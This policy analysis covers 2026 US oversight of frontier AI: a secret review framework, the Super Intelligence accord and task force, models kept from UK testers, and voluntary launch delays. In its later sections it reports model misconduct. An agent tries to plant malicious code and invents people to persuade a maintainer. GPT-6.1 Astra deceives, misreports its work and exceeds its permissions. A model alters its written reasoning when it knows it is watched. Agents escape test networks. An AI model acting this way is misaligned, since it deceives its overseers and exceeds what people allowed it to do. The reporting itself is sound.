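On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August.

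Microsoft, Nvidia and a few smaller companies also attended, according to Forlini. Forlini described the document as a draft and was unsure whether it was final. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) later reported that the White House had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts can be right, because the few smaller companies that attended are a tiny share of the industry.

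The June order does not require the framework to be published, and the White House declined to comment on its decision not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework would keep changing as the technology developed, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

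Governments publish rules and amend them all the time, so the prospect of changes is a poor reason for secrecy. National security is a better reason, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole document secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the agencies responsible have no executive privilege, and that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The government would have a stronger case for refusing him if it could show that the framework was still a draft, because the act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations that precede a decision.

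### What sources disclosed about the contents

The White House released nothing, but people briefed at the 4 August meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The framework covers only closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. The June order doesn't distinguish between closed and open models; the agencies added that distinction when they wrote the framework. The framework therefore excludes the publication of weights, the only form of release that nobody can undo. On safety grounds alone, early access to a model is most useful just before its developer publishes the weights.

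According to Axios, the framework also exempts open models from its restrictions once they have been released. Restrictions would be nearly useless by then anyway. The exemption may reflect industrial policy more than a judgement about danger. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing, though the timing does not prove that he influenced the policy. Officials also told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, the Daily Signal reported.

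During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Axios did not specify whose employees. The order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access to a developer's model, which suggests the limit applies to government staff. Limiting the developer's own staff would burden the developer much more, because it would interrupt their work with the model.

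Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Later tests are more useful because a developer may change a model's safeguards many times in the last few weeks before release, but they also cost the company more. A developer can keep improving an early version while officials test it, whereas waiting for them to review a finished model can cost it up to 30 days of sales.

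No single agency runs the review. Axios' sources could not say who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

### Objections from left and right

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition wrote that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its review (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). It also argued that Congress needed to see the framework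 while debating its own AI laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

The coalition also argued that secrecy helps the biggest developers, because competitors outside the meeting have to guess what officials will ask for. For now, this probably disadvantages most young companies only slightly, since Axios' sources expected the review to leave out many developers of less advanced systems. It would matter more to a small developer that caught up with the leaders and had to decide whether to join a process it had never read about. It already matters to companies that want to become trusted partners, because early access to a strong model is valuable to a security firm.

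Some Democrats in Congress made similar complaints. On the day of the briefing, Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues criticised the administration's standards as opaque and asked how it would carry out the June order, Executive Order 14409 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An August letter posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked for the process and standards the administration uses to limit access to models. It requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

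Some conservatives wanted a stronger system. Before Trump signed the order, a group called Humans First wrote to ask for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The group compared these models with nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government controls by law.

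Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to the combination of "secret, voluntary rules". The combination is odd because the government needs companies to choose to follow voluntary rules, yet it has kept these rules from most of them.

The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported, and it does not appear to have published it since.

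### Early access in practice

Companies were giving the government early access to models before the framework was ready. Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini, who does not say how long officials had it or whether they asked for changes. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it may mainly have formalised what the largest developers were already doing.

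The August reports came out before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose releases could show how the finished framework works. The reports therefore don't show whether the government had early access to these models, how long that access lasted, or whether officials changed a launch date or a customer list.

Early access alone would be weak evidence of government influence on a launch, since CAISI was testing unreleased models under separate agreements long before August. A postponed date, or a partner that the developer had chosen and then dropped, would be better evidence. Such evidence may become harder to find as the review becomes routine. A company that expects officials to take 30 days can include them in its schedule and launch on time. Outsiders would see no delay, although the model might have come out a month earlier without the review.

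### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no apparent legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Six executives signed it with Trump after a lunch on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord calls for risk assessments, internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, and outside reviews. Cyberattacks are among the main risks it covers.

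"Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally reserve the term for a system that is better than humans at every mental task, so the accord's name does not describe the models it covers.

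Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that by 8 November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The meeting on 3 December made the promises somewhat more concrete. Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December and form an internal team to monitor model safety, CNA reported. The companies are also to announce a process by 31 December for various checks, including that their models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

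These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which set no deadlines for safety reports. Using an outside auditor is also an improvement, because in 2023 the companies mostly reported on themselves. However, none of the December milestones requires a company to delay a launch, even if its auditor finds a serious problem.

How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors can see and who can dismiss them. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can already limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a regulator can punish an auditor that does poor work. An AI company unhappy with its safety auditor could presumably hire a more lenient one.

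### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member.

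The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's January deadlines. Trump's post set no timeline, so the period may have begun later.

Another question in the reported charter is whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a law would give officials earlier warning of problems like the one Amazon found in Fable 5, but would not by itself give them power over a launch.

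Clayton has shown little interest in such a power. On 30 September he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he cites how it and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the financial industry. But both regulators had legal powers over the firms they worked with. Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, and nothing published by early October gave Clayton's group a role in enforcing the accord.

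Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. That is a fair criticism of the whole arrangement, because the president created the June review, the accord and the task force without a statute, and he or his successor can abandon them just as easily.

### Who runs the testing centre

In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a 12 October report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally, though the centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

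Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had joined Cairncross's office in asking OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier, in about April, to help manage the centre. If that is right, the heads of the offices that made the June request were also helping to run the centre that tested the model.

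A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to its decisions. The June cases had shown a lack of coordination, but the move would not fully fix it, since Commerce still controls export licences. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

The centre needs the money. Associated Press puts its annual allocation at $10 million, below the $15 million reported in July and about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It also lacks a permanent director. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Chris Fall resigned after three months, and Raman, who leads the body that oversees the centre, took over temporarily in August. A centre this small and understaffed will struggle to test several frontier models in 30 days each, particularly AI agents, which carry out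 long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world.

Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Political pressure could also work against a company that has fallen out with the president. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders are now less able to check because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

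### What a company would risk by declining

The June order imposes no penalty on a company that refuses to take part in the review, but Ropes & Gray called the arrangement "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". The consequences of refusing would probably depend on which part a company refuses.

A company could choose not to ask whether its model was covered. The NSA would then have trouble testing the model before launch, but afterwards it could buy access like any other customer. If its test results worried officials, the Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter, as it did for Fable 5. Kessler hinted to Congress in July that the department could do so again.

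A company could also give officials the model but refuse their advice on who should get it next. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned when Trump signed the order that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials might, for example, reject a developer's partners because of an unrelated quarrel. The order does not give officials a veto, so the developer could ignore their objections, but it would be defying people who might also buy its products or decide on its export licences.

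Refusing to sign the accord would carry the least direct risk, because no reported penalty or benefit depends on signing. But a company that refused would still have to deal with a task force whose leaders include Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the head of an agency that can investigate companies for deceiving consumers.

The company has to weigh these risks against the burden of joining. In the illustration of OpenAI's choice, an order was as bad for the company as a 48-day delay, a figure invented for the example. If officials test the model while the developer is still finishing it, and the review adds only two days, joining makes sense when it lowers the chance of an order by more than 2/48, or about 4 percentage points. If the developer has to hold a finished model for the full 30 days, joining would have to lower the chance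 by more than 30/48, or about 63 points. So a weak threat of an order may be enough to get companies to join a quick review, but a long review needs either a strong threat or some other benefit.

The government could offer developers a benefit for taking part by promising not to impose export controls on a model that had passed the review, unless new evidence emerged. The June order contains no such promise. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch but still lost the model for 18 days. The White House has not published the document that might set out what developers would get in return for joining the review.

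## The request to withhold new models from British testers

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The British institute had no legal right to see any model, but both companies had regularly let it test models before launch. By 12 October the Trump administration had reversed its position after British lobbying.

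### The launch of Claude Mythos 5.1

UK AISI had received early access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models for most of the year. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government had "taken action based on our findings", according to City AM's *AI security officials warn on Anthropic model as Bank to hold meeting*. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have received both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

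At the start of September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, and UK AISI did not get to test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. A British government source quoted in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* said national security officials feared this was the start of a trend.

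In a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee that month, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

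Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review. A rule that only Americans may use a model therefore doesn't explain why British testers could not examine the latest one.

### What the White House asked for

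The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Politico's sources were a senior US official and another person with knowledge of the matter, both unnamed, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. The US official gave the reason that "they're American companies" and said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

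The request extended a practice the administration already applied to private customers. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House called that arrangement voluntary too.

The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to check. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which would fit the policy if US agencies had tested it first. A rule that US agencies go first can exclude UK AISI in practice, though it doesn't have to. If a model is ready for testing 40 days before launch and US agencies have exclusive access for 30 days, UK AISI has ten days left. If the model is ready only 30 days before launch, UK AISI has none, unless the developer postpones the launch for a test that no law requires.

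Nobody has published when officials made the request, so it is also unclear whether it caused UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the link as fact. Minval Politika's source described it only as a suspicion among some British officials, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that officials had some say over who got the model, but not that they had ruled out UK AISI specifically.

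Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is confirmed to have missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request covered the three models that the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company had confirmed this to him by the time he published, and the British government would not normally confirm it either. In January, when asked about early access to the latest models from four American companies, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

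### Why the British arrangement came second

The request forced each company to disappoint one of two governments. A company that withheld its models from UK AISI would face no legal penalty. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), published in Spanish, reported that De Zoete told MPs on 13 October that his institute "doesn't say yes or no to any model" and cannot stop a launch. Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, which oversees the institute, confirmed that the whole British regime was voluntary for the moment.

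The American request came with no stated penalty, but the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose its June controls if Anthropic failed to work with the government on future releases. Giving a new model to a foreign agency against the White House's wishes could have looked like such a failure.

Commerce might also have had a better legal argument against sharing models with UK AISI than against offering them to ordinary customers, who receive only a model's answers. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had received models at several stages of development, configurations not available to the public and internal security information. Some of that could arguably count as controlled technology.

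The choice was also unusually easy commercially. OpenAI's wait for GPT-5.6 held up the general launch for two weeks, whereas skipping a British test need not delay a launch at all. Suppose losing UK AISI's help and goodwill is as bad for a company as one day of delay, and an American order is as bad as 48 days, the invented figure used for OpenAI's decision in June. The company should then comply if it thinks the chance of an order is above 1/48, or about 2%. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, which made it a bad time to risk another order.

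The available evidence suggests that Anthropic gave the American government priority, while OpenAI's conduct is less clear. Neither company is known to have objected in public, although OpenAI had criticised the June request on the day it complied with it.

### What was missing at the launch

UK AISI had recently found serious problems in the previous model. In cyber tests of several models, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had switched on internet access and removed Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so the tests did not represent normal commercial use.

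In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though the company cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. The British testers, who had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, were the obvious outside body to check this result, but they did not have the new model. American testers may have done similar work, but their centre had stopped publishing its safety reports.

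A missed test matters most before a launch, when the developer can still change the safeguards. The small number of users reduced the danger in this case. However, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available, and it uses the same underlying model with more of its abilities blocked. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested that version.

GPT-6 Astra shows what British access can add and how late the public may learn the results. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, the AI Security Institute published its finding that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI could have heard about the problem before the launch, but customers who decided whether to use Astra before 28 September could not have read the finding.

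### For and against testing at home first

Mint and Business Standard report the unnamed US official's explanation differently. Mint reports that the White House wanted time to make "US systems" secure before partners got the models, while Business Standard reports that it wanted to make sure the American-made models themselves were secure.

Under the first version, there is good reason for a head start, because defenders could fix flaws before attackers got the model. But British public bodies have flaws to fix too, and they run much of the same software as American ones. By October, two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Letting both governments start at the same time would add few people to the group with access and could get some shared flaws fixed sooner.

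The second version is a less convincing reason to exclude UK AISI, because checking whether models are secure is a large part of the institute's job. Still, every test site is another place where an unreleased model can leak or cause damage, and an agent in the institute's own tests had reached a real software project. The institute changed its security afterwards and wrote on 1 October that some work remained. No official is known to have cited the incident as a reason for the request. Agents had also escaped from tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the danger is a reason to improve security at every test site, whichever country it is in.

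A simpler argument for the request is national priority. The developers are American, and only the US government can stop them from exporting a model if a test finds something alarming, so it is reasonable for that government to want the information first. This argument would justify a short, fixed head start much better than an open-ended wait, since the small US testing centre could easily become a bottleneck.

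The main argument against the request is that a second skilled tester finds flaws the first one misses. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American government testers both examined OpenAI's products that year. The British looked at safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led to several fixes. The Americans found two other flaws in ChatGPT Agent, one of which could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

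If, for illustration, each team had an independent 60% chance of catching a particular serious flaw, one team alone would miss it 40% of the time, while both would miss it only 16%. Real teams share methods, so the gain from a second team would be smaller but still worthwhile.

A foreign tester also has less reason to protect an American agency's plans or an American administration's reputation. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill, and now on the US government's tolerance, isn't fully independent and has reasons to be tactful about what it publishes.

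### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. It credited Narayan's lobbying. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters version, which added that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and a meeting of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland.

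Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain" access, a word that avoids admitting it had lost any. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. The only model he named as being tested was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as receiving the request. His announcement therefore doesn't establish that UK AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1.

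Neither government has published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether American agencies still test models first or what Britain offered in return. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He also said he was "very confident" of being able to test the latest generation of models.

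In July the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, had already warned more bluntly that Britain risked having its access to critical technology cut off "at the whim of its partners", as quoted in Wired-Gov's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. She spoke after the June export order but before any reports of a threat to UK AISI.

### Whether a British law would have helped

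At the hearing on 13 October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to take British warnings seriously. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said the company would withdraw a model if UK AISI or the intelligence services gave it convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company could halt a model's training or release if it controlled the model. But UK AISI can hardly produce convincing evidence of danger before a launch if another government has asked the company not to share the model.

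In November the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the lack of a legal power to access models among ten weaknesses the committee found. The committee also wanted a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or forbid a model's deployment.

If Britain had held a legal right of access in September, companies would have faced a penalty for refusing Britain too. They would also have had a respectable reason to turn down an informal American request. But if the American government responded with an export-control order, a company could not obey both governments and still launch in Britain on time. It would probably obey the American order and release the model later in Britain, or not at all.

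## Delays that companies chose themselves

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models, citing their own safety standards. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed training its next model and, separately, paused some launches. Both companies presented these decisions as their own, whereas the government had caused the delays in June.

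### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because of the model's results in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

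The same model was better at finishing difficult jobs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before the task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to balance persistence with respect for limits. An agent that works around obstacles gets more done, but some obstacles are limits the user wanted it to respect.

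Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permissions and on telling users what it had done. An outsider would need the tests, the model's results and the passing score to check that judgement, and OpenAI controlled all three.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, so customers got it between 17 and 47 days late, depending on the intended date. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation, and kept its prices for the next version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

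OpenAI rated the new Astra as more dangerous. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra was rated "Critical" for cyber risk and "High" for biological and chemical risk. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach "High" for speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

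It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never released the earlier model and outsiders can't compare the two. In a review of Astra, thezvi called it "pretty misaligned", meaning that it often pursued something other than what the user intended. He also quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave it 37.6% on an alignment measure where the previous best model had scored 9.3%, partly because it asked for permission before acting. Testers at the media company Every complained that it stopped too soon on long coding jobs. Perhaps OpenAI made the model more cautious and accepted some of the old laziness in return.

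### Anthropic's delays to training and release

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a developer builds a new model from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Some coverage confused two separate decisions. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) tied the six weeks to a public release.

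Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

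The other decision was Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the systems that block dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

The training delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The pause on releases has no fixed length and will end when the company decides that its classifiers are good enough.

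Outsiders have a better chance of checking these decisions than they had with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their conclusions, and that Anthropic may remove sensitive information but not findings just because it dislikes them. By November the evaluators included METR (a research organisation that tests AI models), the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

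*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, says that evaluators have had less access than promised, partly because Anthropic wants to protect its intellectual property. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in a November study of how fast the company was improving its models. Even with full access, the evaluators could report that the safeguards were inadequate in January but could not make Anthropic wait longer.

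### Whether officials influenced the delays

The companies' explanations do not rule out a private government request. OpenAI has not mentioned one, which is fairly good evidence that it received none, since it had disclosed and criticised the government's request over GPT-5.6 on the day it complied. But it declined to comment in September when Politico reported that the White House wanted new models kept from British testers. Anthropic's silence is weaker evidence, because the White House objection to wider access to Mythos Preview became public through the press.

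Officials can also influence a release date without asking for anything. OpenAI announced its decision the day before it signed the White House accord, and less than three weeks after the European Commission had raised the possibility of recalling AI models. It was also dealing with the consequences of several security incidents. In one, an experimental model accessed an Australian health database. After another, in which an agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems. It resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A public model that exceeded its permissions would have drawn more attention from regulators.

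Under the August review framework, officials could also raise concerns about a model privately during its review. No public account establishes whether they did so for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic had a more specific reason to worry about officials. The Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 offline in June over a flaw in its safeguards and could do so again. A company with that experience would be reluctant to release a stronger model with classifiers it considered inadequate, even if no official had asked it to wait.

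Fear of an order probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's delay. If an order was as bad as a 48-day delay, as in the GPT-5.6 illustration, that fear would by itself justify waiting 17 days only if releasing GPT-6.1 Astra raised the chance of an order by more than 35 percentage points. Waiting 47 days would require an increase of about 98 points. OpenAI had other reasons to wait, including the risk that the model would harm customers.

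Expected legislation may have influenced when Amodei announced the delay more than it influenced the decision to delay. He published the essay less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had expressed anger at the AI industry. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, and they did. A company that had just delayed its own model was in a better position to tell the new Congress what the law should require. But Anthropic had already decided on the delay by late October, when it disclosed in its stock-market prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights, according to Freedom Bunker.

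The prospectus is also relevant to a popular accusation that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to describe the delay accurately there. But a company can fall behind schedule and also use the time to improve security, so only someone with access to Anthropic's internal plans could say how much of the delay was deliberate.

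### What the companies gave up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also gave up the work that the reassigned engineers would have done on new capabilities. These were real sacrifices, though investors were not obviously alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up 8% at $99 on the day of the announcement, according to a Financial Times report cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic: Βάζει φρένο στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

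OpenAI's sacrifice is harder to judge, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was therefore partly about product quality. A better test of restraint would be whether a company holds back a model that customers would buy but that could endanger other people. Anthropic's classifiers come closer to that test, because they protect third parties and often annoy customers.

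Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

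Competition also limits how much a company will do alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on more capable models, although safety and security work can start sooner. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's safety framework, revised in 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

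### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

Amodei therefore wants Congress to impose similar restraint on every frontier developer. His proposal would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and would put evaluators inside each company. Government agencies or licensed private testers would also examine the models, mainly for risks involving biology, cyberattacks and loss of control.

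The government could block a model if testing revealed an unacceptable risk. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises this power as covering release, training and internal use, subject to "a defined administrative process". The government could also block a model that had passed a set level of capability without a matching improvement in safety and security. Amodei suggested that Congress could authorise CAISSI, the renamed American testing centre, to decide when a pause is warranted.

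He also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. He was open to both methods but more "enthusiastic" about blocking particular models, because that gives developers an incentive to make their technology safer. If a law cut every developer's research computing by 30%, a company with excellent safeguards would face the same limit as one with poor safeguards, and neither could get the computing back by improving. If officials could block models instead, the first company could continue while the second fixed its safeguards. A computing limit would be easier to enforce, however, because counting chips is simpler than judging whether safeguards match a model's abilities.

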